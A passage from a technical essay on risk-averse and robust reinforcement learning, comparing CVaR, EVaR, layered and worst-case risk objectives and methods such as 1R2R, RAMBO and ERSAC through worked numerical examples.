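They are equal when $n$ is about $0.9\,T$, so in this example CVaR at 0.05 leaves roughly the margin a designer would need after observing a single episode. The margin is too large if the designer has more data than that, and too small if the designer has less.

*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes CVaR over the posterior distribution of the transition probabilities instead of over the return. The resulting margin shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, as the confidence margin does. *SENTINEL* (2021), which uses ensembles of distributional networks, also measures epistemic risk separately, and that part of its risk measure vanishes as the agent learns the MDP.

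Scarce data can even make CVaR's set of models narrower. Many planners estimate transition probabilities by counting outcomes, so if an action has been tried only once, the estimated model gives the one observed outcome a probability of 1. A failure with a true probability of 10 per cent has about a 35 per cent chance of not appearing in ten trials. If it doesn't appear, its estimated probability is zero, as it was for action C.

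### Escaping to transitions that look certain

So far the policy has been fixed. An optimiser can make the problem worse, because it can choose where to go.

Suppose the robot has two routes, a main aisle and a ramp. The designer has run the robot along the main aisle 1,000 times, with a return of 10 in 900 runs and 6 in the other 100. The designer has run it on the ramp only once, with a return of 7. A model fitted to these data assigns probability 1 to a return of 7 on the ramp.

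An agent that maximises the nominal mean takes the aisle, which has a mean of 9.6 against the ramp's 7. An agent that maximises CVaR at 0.1 takes the ramp, which has a CVaR of 7 against the aisle's 6. One run is very little evidence about the ramp, which might really return nothing half the time and have a mean of 3.5. Risk aversion has moved the agent from a well-tested route to a barely tested one. Lowering $\alpha$ can't reverse this, because the agent prefers the ramp at every level below about 0.13.

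This happens because the adversary can change only what the policy's randomness allows. Godbout and Durand define the permitted reweightings around the trajectory distribution of the policy under evaluation. The adversary can therefore make an occasional return of 6 on the aisle certain, but it can't change anything on the ramp. In a robust MDP, by contrast, the designer fixes the ambiguity set before the agent chooses a policy, and can give the ramp a wide range because there is little data on it, in which case the worst-case mean favours the aisle.

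*Robust Markov Decision Processes* lists this dependence on the policy among the differences between risk-averse MDPs and ordinary robust ones. For nonrandomised policies, a designer can put all the perturbations in one common set by letting the adversary's choices depend on past actions as well as past states. But that set still leaves every apparently certain transition unchanged, so the agent can avoid the perturbations just as easily.

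### Small errors over long episodes

The errors above involve transitions that the model rules out or for which the designer has little data. CVaR's set can also exclude a model that differs from this one in only one ordinary probability.

Suppose the slip probability is 10 per cent instead of 5. An average episode then has 20 slips in its 200 steps. Each slip is twice as likely as the designer believed, and each clean step is $0.90/0.95$ times as likely. An episode with exactly 20 slips therefore has the likelihood ratio

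$$2^{20}\times\left(\frac{0.90}{0.95}\right)^{180}\approx 62.$$

CVaR's set can contain the true model only if $1/\alpha$ is at least this large, so $\alpha$ must be below about 0.016. Even that isn't enough, because each additional slip multiplies the ratio by about 2.1, and 44 per cent of real episodes have more than 20 slips. The limit applies to every possible trajectory, including one with 200 slips, so the set contains the true model only if $\alpha$ is below $10^{-60}$.

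The requirement for an average episode alone grows quickly with the length of the task:

| Steps | Average slips | Likelihood ratio with that many slips | Largest $\alpha$ that allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 10 | 7.9 | 0.13 |
| 200 | 20 | 62 | 0.016 |
| 400 | 40 | 3,900 | 0.00026 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 930 million | 0.000000001 |

The shared budget prevents the worst from happening at every step, which Chow and colleagues consider an advantage. But a misestimated slip probability affects every step, so the budget excludes this kind of error unless the episode is short or the error is small.

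The entropic value at risk handles the example better because its set limits the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio, not the largest ratio. For the true slip probability this average divergence is

$$200\left(0.10\log\frac{0.10}{0.05}+0.90\log\frac{0.90}{0.95}\right)\approx 4.13.$$

EVaR limits the KL divergence, which is an average log-likelihood ratio, to $\log(1/\alpha)$, so EVaR at $\alpha = 0.016$ admits the true model. Episodes with many more slips no longer matter individually because they have little weight in the average.

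With a reward of 1 per clean step, the true mean return is 180. CVaR at level 0.016 is about 181.6, which is too high to be a lower bound, while EVaR at the same level is almost exactly 180. EVaR still needs a lower level for longer tasks, however. Doubling the number of steps doubles the divergence, which squares the required level to 0.00026.

A set that limits each step separately doesn't have to change with the length of the task. Nested CVaR at 0.5, for example, lets the adversary double the slip probability at every step and also gives 180 here. The same level would let the adversary make a fair coin land on the bad side every time, so it suits the slip probability and little else. If the designer mainly fears that the slip probability is wrong, an interval for that probability describes the error more directly than any of these levels.

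### Outside the set, the policy may still work

When the true model lies outside the set, the designer loses the guarantee, but the policy doesn't necessarily perform badly. In the slip example, CVaR at 0.001 is about 178, which is below the true mean of 180, so the bound happens to hold even though the set excludes the true model.

Sometimes the bound holds for a better reason. CVaR depends only on the distribution of the return, so the guarantee doesn't require a limit on every trajectory's likelihood ratio. It is enough that no value of the return becomes more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely:

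$$\frac{Q(R=r)}{P_0(R=r)}\le\frac{1}{\alpha}\quad\text{for every }r\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \mathbb{E}_Q[R]\ge \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R).$$

This holds because averaging the likelihood ratio over all trajectories with the same return leaves the mean return unchanged and produces factors that CVaR permits.

The weaker condition can make a large difference. Suppose a direct route includes two steps beside the dock, where any slip causes a fall. The robot earns 200 if it gets past and nothing if it falls, and slips elsewhere are harmless. A detour always returns 178. The designer again believes the slip probability is 5 per cent when it is really 10.

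| | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, 5% slips | 180.5 | 178 |
| CVaR at 0.5, 5% slips | 161 | 178 |
| Mean, 10% slips | 162 | 178 |

The robot still makes 200 steps, so some trajectories have enormous likelihood ratios. But the probability of a fall rises only from 9.75 to 19 per cent, a ratio of 1.95, and CVaR at 0.5 allows ratios up to 2. The CVaR of 161 is a lower bound on the true mean of 162. An agent maximizing CVaR also takes the detour, which is the better route under the true model, while one maximizing the nominal mean takes the direct route.

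Risk aversion helps here because the error makes a bad outcome more frequent, and the nominal model already includes that outcome. To check for this pattern, a designer can list the outcomes that would ruin an episode and estimate how much more likely each could be in reality than in the model. If the model gives an outcome zero probability, lowering $\alpha$ won't help with that outcome.

### Robust agents and known gambles

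The reverse inference, from robustness to risk aversion, fails more simply, because a robust MDP still scores each model by its mean return.

Suppose the robot can also use a lift, which in 10,000 runs returned 20 half the time and nothing otherwise, for a mean of 10. The statistical margin on this mean is only about 0.2, so even its worst-case mean exceeds the 9.6 estimated for the aisle. An agent that maximises the worst-case mean therefore takes the lift and gets nothing half the time. More data make it more confident in this choice. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes how evidence makes the beliefs in an agent's ambiguity set more alike until the worst case over them has no effect. An agent with no separate aversion to risk then maximises the expected value.

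The same separation appears in Bayesian methods. Han and colleagues point to a 2023 framework by Wang and Zhou that applies a risk measure to uncertain transition probabilities but is risk-neutral towards random costs. The term "risk-averse" can obscure this difference. Wang and Blanchet call worst-case evaluation a "risk-averse response" to misspecification, although their objective takes the ordinary average over outcomes within each model.

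Risk aversion can also lower mean return without adding any robustness. Suppose 10,000 further runs on the ramp all return 7, so the designer can be almost certain that the model of the ramp is right. The CVaR agent still prefers the ramp to the aisle, as it did when the designer had tried the ramp only once, but it gives up a mean of 2.6 per run with no model error to guard against. Over 1,000 runs the aisle would return about 9,600, with a standard deviation of only 38, while the ramp would return 7,000. The ramp makes sense if a single return of 6 does serious harm that a return of 7 does not, but that reason for avoiding risk would apply equally to a designer who knew every probability exactly.

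### Telling the two apart from choices

If risk aversion and robustness are different aims, an observer might hope to tell from an agent's choices which one it has. Economists have studied this question for multiplier preferences, a criterion that Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced in 2001 for decision makers who have a best guess $q$ of the true probabilities but don't fully trust it. The value of an action $f$ with utility $u(f)$ is

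$$V(f)=\min_p\Big\{\mathbb{E}_p[u(f)]+\frac{1}{\theta}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\Big\}.$$

A larger $\theta$ means less trust in $q$. (Economists usually write the penalty with the reciprocal of this $\theta$.) The minimum is the entropic risk measure applied to utility, so it ranks actions in the same order as

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[-e^{-\theta u(f)}\big].$$

This is an ordinary expected utility with a more concave utility function. An agent that distrusts its model can therefore make the same choices as one that trusts the model completely but is more risk-averse.

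Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, explains that no pattern of choices can distinguish risk aversion from concern about model error if every choice involves the same kind of uncertainty, for which the agent has only its own best guess. He credits this observation to earlier authors, going back to Jacobson in 1973. The two can be distinguished only when the agent faces at least two sources of uncertainty and trusts one more than the other.

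Ellsberg's urns provide two such sources. Let a ticket have a utility of 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses, and set $\theta=1$. The contents of one urn are known, so there is no model error to guard against, and a ticket is worth its mean utility of 0.5. For the unknown urn, if the best guess is a one-half chance of winning, a ticket is worth about 0.38. An agent that is only risk-averse values both tickets equally.

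The gap can also be used to measure $\theta$. Strzalecki proposes asking a person for two sure payments, one as good as a ticket on the known urn and the other as good as a ticket on the unknown urn. The first shows the curvature of the utility function, and the second then gives $\theta$. Suppose the prize is 1 and the person answers 0.50 for the known urn and 0.45 for the unknown one. The first answer fits a utility equal to money, and the second gives $\theta\approx 0.4$. With only the second answer, an observer couldn't tell whether the missing 0.05 reflects distrust of the odds or dislike of risk.

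His main theorem concerns the broader class of variational preferences, which allow any suitable penalty for departing from the best guess. It uses Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle to single out multiplier preferences. Under this principle, if two actions have the same results outside some event, the choice between them shouldn't depend on what those shared results are. If at least three separate events matter to the agent, a variational preference satisfies the principle exactly when its penalty is a multiple of the KL divergence.

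Every other penalty, including a hard limit on the models, therefore leads to some choices that no expected utility can explain. CVaR at any level below 1 does this, for example. But such choices don't establish that the agent is guarding against model error. CVaR under a single nominal model depends only on the distribution of the return, so aversion to bad outcomes explains these choices equally well.

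Strzalecki also treats the case in which neither source has objective odds. Call the source that the agent trusts more $a$ and the other $b$. The criterion becomes

$$V(f)=\min_{p_b}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{p_b}\big[\mathbb{E}_{q_a}[u(f)]\big]+\frac{1}{\theta}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_b\,\|\,q_b)\Big\}.$$

The adversary can change the probabilities of $b$ but not those of $a$. For the robot, $a$ could be slips on a floor with years of records and $b$ slips on a newly laid one. If the designer instead applies the entropic measure to the whole return under one nominal model, the adversary can change the slip probabilities on both floors, and the robot treats the floors alike when those probabilities are equal under the nominal model. It then makes the same choices as an ordinary risk-averse agent, even if the designer added the penalty to protect against a wrong model.

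## Combining risk aversion with robustness

An agent can treat a floor with years of records differently from a newly laid one only if its objective separates randomness from ignorance. Some objectives do this, and others deliberately merge the two.

### Four objectives

Let $M$ be the unknown model, $\chi$ the designer's posterior over models, and $R$ the return of one episode under a fixed policy. The first objective draws a model from the posterior, draws an episode from that model, and takes the CVaR of the resulting return:

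$$\text{pooled:}\quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R),\qquad M\sim\chi,\;\; R\sim P(\cdot\mid M).$$

The second averages over the randomness within each model and applies a risk measure only to the differences between models:

$$\text{risk over models:}\quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\beta^{M\sim\chi}\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid M]\big).$$

*Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses this objective and describes it as maximising performance for the "least likely" models. This is misleading because the formula selects the models with the lowest mean return, and those models may be quite likely.

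An older version uses a quantile. Under the percentile criterion, which Erick Delage and Shie Mannor studied in 2010, the designer looks for the highest guarantee $y$ that holds with posterior probability $1-\varepsilon$:

$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\; y\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{M\sim\chi}\big(\mathbb{E}^{\pi,M}[R]\ge y\big)\ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

If an ambiguity set contains the true model with posterior probability $1-\varepsilon$, the worst-case mean over that set can't exceed the best $y$ for the same policy. Solving a robust MDP therefore gives a safe but often pessimistic answer to the percentile problem. Ou and Bi list Delage and Mannor's paper among those that showed that robust methods are conservative. But the percentile criterion ignores how far performance falls below the quantile. At $\varepsilon=0.05$, a disastrous model with probability 0.04 may not affect the score, though it does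 affect CVaR over models.

Soft-robust variants blend the average over models with a risk measure. One form is

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{M}\big[\mathbb{E}[R\mid M]\big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta^{M}\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid M]\big),$$

where $\lambda=0$ gives the ordinary Bayesian mean and $\lambda=1$ gives the pure risk measure over models.

The remaining two objectives also account for randomness within each model:

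$$\text{layered:}\;\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\beta^{M\sim\chi}\big(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R\mid M)\big),\qquad \text{worst-case CVaR:}\;\; \min_{M\in\mathcal{P}}\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R\mid M).$$

They differ in what the designer can set:

| Objective | Caution about randomness | Caution about ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled CVaR | $\alpha$ | The same $\alpha$ |
| Risk over models of the mean | None | $\beta$ or $\varepsilon$ |
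| Layered CVaR | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ |
| Worst-case CVaR | $\alpha$ | The set $\mathcal{P}$ |

The three coins from the second section show how the first two diverge. All levels are 0.1.

| Coin | Pooled, one toss | Pooled, average of 100 tosses | Risk over models, per toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| Stuck | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.4 |

Unlike pooled CVaR, risk over models ranks the coins in the same way however many tosses there are, because it charges nothing for randomness.

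### One budget or two

The difference between pooled and layered objectives is easiest to see from the adversary's side. In the pooled problem, the adversary multiplies the joint probability of a model and a trajectory $\tau$ by a factor $\xi(M,\tau)\le 1/\alpha$. Any such factor splits into two parts:

$$\xi(M,\tau)\;=\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\xi\mid M]}_{\text{change to the model}}\;\times\;\underbrace{\frac{\xi(M,\tau)}{\mathbb{E}[\xi\mid M]}}_{\text{change to the luck}}.$$

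(The second part doesn't matter for a model whose weight the adversary sets to zero.) The limit applies to the product, so at $\alpha=0.1$ an adversary who makes a bad model ten times as likely cannot also make bad episodes more likely within that model. The layered problem has separate limits, $1/\beta$ for models and $1/\alpha$ for luck.

Two inequalities follow. An adversary who spends the pooled budget entirely on models can reach the worst case for risk over models at the same level, so pooled CVaR is never higher than that objective. And since the two layered factors multiply to at most $1/(\alpha\beta)$,

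$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\beta}(R)\;\le\;\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta^{M}\big(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R\mid M)\big).$$

A designer who can compute only pooled CVaR can therefore still get a lower bound on a layered objective.

Han and colleagues argue for two layers with the example of a policymaker who wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5 per cent but doesn't know the income distribution. The policymaker could pool the possible distributions and take the CVaR at 0.05, or take the CVaR at 0.05 of each distribution and then the CVaR at 0.5 of those values. Han and colleagues consider the second method fairer and more rational.

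Suppose two populations are equally likely. In one, 5 per cent of people earn nothing and everyone else earns 40,000. In the other, everyone earns 20,000. The pooled figure is 10,000, because half of the poorest 5 per cent of the mixture earn nothing and the other half earn 20,000. But the poorest 5 per cent don't earn 10,000 in either population. The layered figure is 0, which is what the poorest 5 per cent earn in the worse population.

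The layered objective isn't always more protective. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that everyone earns nothing and a 95 per cent chance that everyone earns 20,000. Pooled CVaR at 0.05 is 0, while the layered figure is 18,000, because an outer level of 0.5 at most doubles the probability of the bad population. The example supports setting the two levels separately, but the outer level of 0.5 still needs justification.

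### Risk-averse planning with a belief

So far the policy has been fixed, and the agent may be able to learn which model is true while it acts. The usual formulation is the Bayes-adaptive MDP, in which the state includes the agent's current belief $b$ as well as its physical situation. After the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and reaches $s'$, the probability of each model changes according to Bayes' rule, and the predicted probability of $s'$ averages over the belief:

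$$b'(M)\;\propto\; b(M)\,P_M(s'\mid s,a),\qquad P(s'\mid s,b,a)=\sum_M b(M)\,P_M(s'\mid s,a).$$

The Bayes-adaptive MDP turns an unknown MDP into a known but much larger one. According to *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), earlier work that assumed a distribution over models took the expected return within each model. The paper introduces a method that instead maximises the CVaR of the return in the Bayes-adaptive MDP, and Rigter includes this method in his thesis. It applies pooled CVaR to a policy that can respond to what it learns.

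The stuck coin is riskier than the fair coin when the agent can't react to the tosses, but it can be much safer when the agent can learn from them. Suppose an agent calls heads or tails before each of ten tosses and earns 1 for each correct call. With the fair coin, no policy has a CVaR at 0.1 above about 2.3. With the stuck coin, always calling heads has a CVaR of 0, since all ten calls may be wrong. But an agent that calls heads once and then calls whichever side came up first earns 9 or 10, so its CVaR is 9.

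Pooled CVaR also affects how an agent experiments. An agent that maximises the mean will try an unfamiliar action if the expected benefit of the information outweighs the average loss from trying it. A risk-averse agent also takes into account the episodes in which the experiment goes badly, so it may prefer a less informative test with a smaller possible loss.

To find such a policy, Rigter treats the problem as a game between the agent and an adversary who perturbs the predicted transitions within a budget. His algorithm uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. The adversary can choose from a continuous range of perturbations, so the algorithm uses Bayesian optimisation to decide which ones to try. The method is designed for small, discrete sets of states and actions, and it needs a prior over models. Because the agent's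 choices depend on the adversary's remaining budget, the method is also vulnerable to the flaw in risk-level dynamic programming that affects Chow and colleagues' value iteration.

### One risk measure for a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't run experiments. If it trains inside a model fitted to that dataset, it tends to find places where the model predicts better outcomes than it would really get. Researchers call the resulting mismatch between the data and the policy's behaviour distributional shift.

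Earlier risk-sensitive methods used one technique to keep the policy near the data and a separate risk-sensitive algorithm to avoid bad luck. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2023) uses a single risk measure for both purposes. Its method, 1R2R, trains the policy on simulated episodes from learned models. At each step, it considers several predicted next states and reweights them so that those with low estimated values occur more often. The weights come from the adversary in the dual form of the risk measure.

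Suppose ten learned models each predict the value of the state that follows an action. For a familiar action, nine predictions are 10 and one is 6, which reflects real randomness in the data. For an unfamiliar action, nine are 12 and one is 0, which reflects disagreement among the models.

| | Mean of the predictions | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar action | 9.6 | 6 |
| Unfamiliar action | 10.8 | 0 |

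An agent that maximises the mean takes the unfamiliar action and moves into states the data doesn't cover. With CVaR at 0.1, the simulation always continues from the worst of the ten predictions, so the agent stays with the familiar action without needing a separate penalty for unfamiliarity. But this depends on the models disagreeing. If all ten predict 12, which can happen when they share the same error, the risk measure doesn't deter the agent from the unfamiliar action.

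The method also treats differences between predictions the same way whatever their cause. If thousands of trials had shown that an action leads to a value of 12 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, its CVaR would still be 0, and the agent would still avoid it.

Rigter and colleagues report strong performance on deterministic benchmarks and better results than existing approaches on risk-sensitive objectives in stochastic domains. Both findings fit the design. In a deterministic environment, predictions can differ only because of ignorance or model error, so the risk measure acts purely as pessimism about the model. In a stochastic environment with a risk-averse goal, the designer wants to avoid spread from both model uncertainty and chance. A single measure is harder to use in a stochastic environment when the designer cares only about the mean. The agent needs caution to stay near the data,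 but more caution also makes it avoid good gambles with known odds.

RAMBO, the robust method in Rigter's thesis, is a better match for that kind of goal. It trains the learned model as an adversary, so that the model makes pessimistic predictions for actions outside the dataset. The policy still maximises its mean return under that model. Other work keeps pessimism about the data separate from risk aversion. *Pessimism Meets Risk*, for example, studies how to optimise the entropic risk measure from a fixed dataset when the transition probabilities are linear in known features.

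### Two risk measures at every step

Han and colleagues apply two risk measures at every step, an inner one to the randomness of the next state and an outer one to the uncertainty about transition probabilities. Their paper minimises costs. For rewards, the equation for the best policy under a posterior $\chi$ becomes

$$V(s)=\max_a\;\rho_{\text{outer}}^{M\sim\chi}\Big(\rho_{\text{inner}}^{s'\sim P_M(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big)\Big).$$

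If the inner and outer measures are both the mean, the formulation is conventional Bayesian reinforcement learning. If only the inner measure is the mean, the formulation includes Wang and Zhou's 2023 framework. If the posterior is certain, the outer measure has no effect and only nested risk remains.

Applying the outer measure at every step can be too pessimistic, as with other nested measures. For example, an episode might consist of tossing ten different coins, each with an unknown probability of heads that is independently and equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. If the outer measure is CVaR at level 0.5, applying it once, over models, to the expected number of heads gives about 4.75, because all ten coins are unlikely to be of the worse type. Applying it at every toss gives 4, which is the expected number if all ten are of the worse type.

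The agent alternates between acting, updating its posterior and solving this equation again. Han and colleagues prove that the posterior converges to the true training environment if every state can be reached from every other and the agent never stops exploring. The outer measure then fades while the inner one remains. They also bound the number of observed transitions sufficient for a near-optimal policy when both measures are CVaR. For small error tolerances, the largest term in that bound grows with

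$$\frac{1}{\alpha_{\text{inner}}^2\,\alpha_{\text{outer}}^2}.$$

With both levels at 0.1, the bound is 10,000 times as large as with both at 1. It may not be tight, but it gives some sense of how hard it is to estimate a tail of a tail.

Their experiments include an inventory problem that separates risk aversion from robustness well. A shop faces random demand between 0 and 10 units, pays a fixed cost of 3 for each order, and then pays 1 for each unit left over and 2 for each unit it can't supply. When demand follows the nominal distribution, the best policies are:

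| Objective | Reorder when stock is at or below | Order up to |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 8 |
| Inner CVaR at 0.5 | 4 | 8 |
| Inner CVaR at 0.2 | 5 | 8 |
| Worst-case mean, KL set | 4 | 7 |

Risk aversion makes the shop reorder sooner, but the target stays at 8 because the nominal distribution of demand hasn't changed. The robust policy allows for a different distribution, so it changes the target too.

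A second problem is a betting game in which ten coins, each with a 0.6 probability of heads, are tossed every round. The agent sees the number of heads and may bet 1 that the next number will be higher or lower. It loses the bet if the number is the same. An agent that maximises the mean abstains only after six heads, while one that uses an inner CVaR at level 0.5 abstains after five, six or seven. The published policy for level 0.2 looks wrong because it abstains after two heads, when a bet on more heads would lose only about 1.2 per cent of the time and average 0.88 over its worst fifth of outcomes.

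To test robustness, Han and colleagues trained agents for 2,000 steps and evaluated them in environments with changed probabilities, averaging over 50 runs. In the betting game, the probability of heads ranged from 0.3 to 0.9. An outer CVaR at 0.6 led to lower worst-case costs than an outer mean. Methods with a fixed ambiguity set had an advantage only when the size of the change matched the size of the set. For large changes, all the methods performed similarly.

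The posterior describes the training environment, but the tests take place in other environments. More training data makes the agent surer that the coins land heads 60 per cent of the time, but doesn't show whether they will do so after deployment. The outer measure therefore has less effect as training continues, even if the training and deployment environments differ as much as ever. Han and colleagues suggest stopping training early to preserve robustness, but the uncertainty left at an arbitrary stopping point has no particular connection to the change the designer fears. An ambiguity set around the final estimate, or a posterior that allows for drift, would address that change more directly.

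The evidence for the outer measure is weaker in the most realistic test. Han and colleagues used the method to hedge one-year call options on two Chinese stock indices, adjusting the position monthly. All the learned policies used the mean as the inner measure.

| Method | Loss, CSI 300 | Loss, SSE 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Outer CVaR, inner mean | 401.23 | 189.86 |
| Outer mean, inner mean | 95.62 | 98.95 |
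| Black-Scholes hedging | 454.86 | 253.25 |

Both learned policies lost less than the standard hedge, but the one with outer CVaR lost about four times as much as the plain Bayesian policy on the first index and almost twice as much on the second. The extra loss might be a reasonable premium for protection against tail losses, but the experiment can't show whether it is. It covers only one option on each index, over nearly the same year, and tail losses can't be estimated from a single outcome.

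### Sets of plausible action values

*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* approaches the fixed-dataset problem without a model of the transitions. Its method, Epistemic Robust Soft Actor-Critic (ERSAC), builds on SAC-N, which trains $N$ networks to estimate the value of each action and takes the lowest estimate for each. ERSAC defines a set $\mathcal{U}(s)$ of plausible value vectors, with one entry per action, and scores the policy against the worst vector:

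$$\min_{q\in\mathcal{U}(s)}\;\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,q(a).$$

The shape of the set determines whether the adversary can take the estimate for each action from a different network. Suppose one network estimates the values of two actions as 10 and 0, and another estimates them as 0 and 10. A policy that picks each action half the time is worth 5 under either network's estimates. SAC-N takes the minimum for each action separately, which corresponds to a box-shaped set, and values the policy at 0. The convex hull contains only weighted averages of the networks' vectors, so it gives 5.

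An ellipsoid also takes the relationship between actions into account. If the estimates have mean vector $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the worst value in an ellipsoid of radius $\Upsilon$ is

$$\pi^\top\mu-\Upsilon\sqrt{\pi^\top\Sigma\,\pi}.$$

The second term penalizes disagreement about the policy as a whole. In the example, the errors cancel, so the penalty is zero. Another variant replaces the ensemble with a single network, called an Epinet, that produces a different plausible value vector for each random input.

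The experiments vary the amount of data and how they were collected. Returns in the table are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and a reference policy scores 100. Each figure is an average over three data-collecting policies. The ellipsoid covers 90 per cent of the ensemble's estimates.

| Environment and dataset | SAC-N | Convex hull | Ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, 10 transitions per state | 47 | 58 | 60 |
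| RiverSwim, 1,000 per state | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Machine replacement, 100 per state | 97 | 96 | 95 |
| LunarLander, 1,000 in total | 69 | 74 | 97 |
| LunarLander, 100,000 in total | 98 | 100 | 104 |

The gains are large with small datasets and mostly disappear as the data grow, as they should if the sets measure ignorance. The machine-replacement result shows that the ellipsoid isn't always better, although the difference is small. In LunarLander, the ellipsoid clearly outperforms the convex hull with little data, so preventing the adversary from mixing networks doesn't explain the whole gain.

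ERSAC maximises a worst-case mean and its scores are average returns, so these results do not measure protection from bad luck. The policies that collected the data were risk-seeking, risk-neutral or risk-averse, but this changed the datasets' contents, not ERSAC's objective. The paper leaves risk-aware objectives for future work.

### Worst-case CVaR

To protect against bad luck even when the model is wrong, a designer can take the worst CVaR over an ambiguity set. According to Han and colleagues, Ni and Lai (2024) do this for static CVaR, Jaimungal and colleagues (2022) add ambiguity sets to static risk, and Queeney and Benosman (2023) add them to nested risk.

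For one natural choice of set, the second parameter turns out to be redundant. Suppose the set contains every model under which no trajectory is more than $\kappa$ times as likely as in the nominal model. For a nonrandomised policy,

$$\min_{Q:\;Q/P_0\le\kappa}\;\mathrm{CVaR}^{Q}_\alpha(R)\;=\;\mathrm{CVaR}^{P_0}_{\alpha/\kappa}(R).$$

The adversary chooses a model by multiplying probabilities by up to $\kappa$, and CVaR then multiplies them by up to $1/\alpha$. Together they can reach any permitted factor up to $\kappa/\alpha$. When the return is 0, 4 or 10 with probabilities 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80, CVaR at 0.2 is 3. If the adversary may also double the probability of any trajectory, the worst CVaR at 0.2 is 2, which equals the nominal CVaR at 0.1.

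With this kind of set, the two parameters have the same effect, and neither changes action C's score of 9. Robust CVaR adds something new only if the set contains errors that a uniform limit on likelihood ratios can't describe, for example if it allows a wide range of errors for actions with little data and a narrow range for the rest.

The set also has to cover errors in the tail. Yoo and Woo (2025), in *Model Risk-sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that small errors in an estimated return can cause large errors in the estimated risk, so they minimise the worst risk across a set of plausible scenarios. For example, moving 1 per cent of the probability from a return of 10 to a return of 0 lowers the mean by 0.1, but it can lower CVaR at $\alpha=0.05$ by 2.

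### Choosing one level or two

A single pooled level leaves only one parameter to explain. The designer also doesn't have to work out which part of an ensemble's disagreement is randomness, which is often impossible to do. Pooling also suits someone who will experience only one episode, such as a patient, for whom the harm from a treatment is the same whether it came from chance or from a doctor's ignorance.

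But there are reasonable choices that no pooled level can produce. Return to the optimistic designer in the second section, whose prior and four successful trials gave action C a 13/14 chance of paying 9. Action B pays 10 with a well-measured probability of 0.8, and A pays 5 for certain. The designer might want to accept B's known odds but distrust C until there are more trials. For $\alpha$ above 0.2, the pooled values are

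$$\text{B: }\;10-\frac{2}{\alpha},\qquad\qquad \text{C: }\;9-\frac{0.64}{\alpha}.$$

B would beat C only if $\alpha$ were above 1.36, which is impossible. A pooled agent chooses C at levels above about 0.16 and A at lower levels, but never B. With risk taken over models at level 0.1, the agent values C at about 7.0 and B at 8, so it chooses B. After 32 successes, C's value rises to about 8.3 and the agent switches to C. This is the behaviour the designer wanted, and getting it from a single-episode score requires a separate level for ignorance.

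The two approaches also respond differently to data. Let $a$ be the standard deviation of the return due to randomness and $b$ the standard deviation of its mean due to ignorance. If both are roughly normal and independent, with all levels equal, the margins below the mean are

$$\text{pooled: }\;k\sqrt{a^2+b^2},\qquad \text{layered: }\;k\,(a+b),\qquad \text{risk over models: }\;k\,b,$$

where $k$ is about 2.06 at level 0.05. The warehouse robot, which makes 200 steps with an estimated slip probability of 5 per cent, needs these margins:

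| Steps in the data | Risk over models | Pooled | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 15.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 7.0 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.9 | 6.4 | 7.3 |

Randomness alone requires a margin of about 6.4. With 1,000 steps of data, ignorance adds 2.8 to the layered margin but only 0.6 to the pooled one, because squaring greatly reduces the smaller source's contribution. This makes the pooled margin a poor choice if the robot will make hundreds of trips, since errors due to ignorance don't average out across trips.

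A designer can correct much of this without a second parameter by pooling over the whole deployment instead of one episode. Over 100 trips with the same unknown slip probability, the pooled margin on the average return is about 2.9, nearly all of it due to not knowing that probability. With the same change, an agent that must commit to one action for 100 rounds now chooses B over C, because the pooled CVaR at level 0.1 of the average payment is about 7.3 for B and at most 7.0 for C.

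A designer with a credible posterior would therefore do well to start with pooled CVaR over the number of episodes that the affected person or organisation will actually face. A second level is worth adding when the designer trusts the posterior less than the measured odds. For example, a company might accept a known rate of dropped parcels at an old warehouse but require a much larger safety margin at a new one, where its prior is little more than a guess. If it can't defend any prior for the new site, worst-case CVaR over a range of plausible slip rates reflects what it knows more accurately than a posterior does.

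## Computing a CVaR-optimal policy

Finding a policy that maximises static CVaR, pooled or not, is harder than maximising the mean. A widely used algorithm for this can return the wrong policy, along with a value that no policy achieves.

### Why the usual recursion fails

Ordinary MDPs have a Bellman equation, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it:

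$$V_t(s)=\max_a\;\mathbb{E}\big[r+V_{t+1}(s')\big].$$

Dynamic programming works for the mean return because the mean return is an average of the means after each possible next state. The best action in a state therefore doesn't depend on how the agent got there, though under static CVaR it can.

Suppose the first step of an episode gives a reward of 0 or 6 with equal probability and leads to the same state either way. The agent then chooses between a certain reward of 4 and a gamble that gives 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise.

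| After a first reward of 0 | After a first reward of 6 | CVaR at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sure 4 | Sure 4 | 4 |
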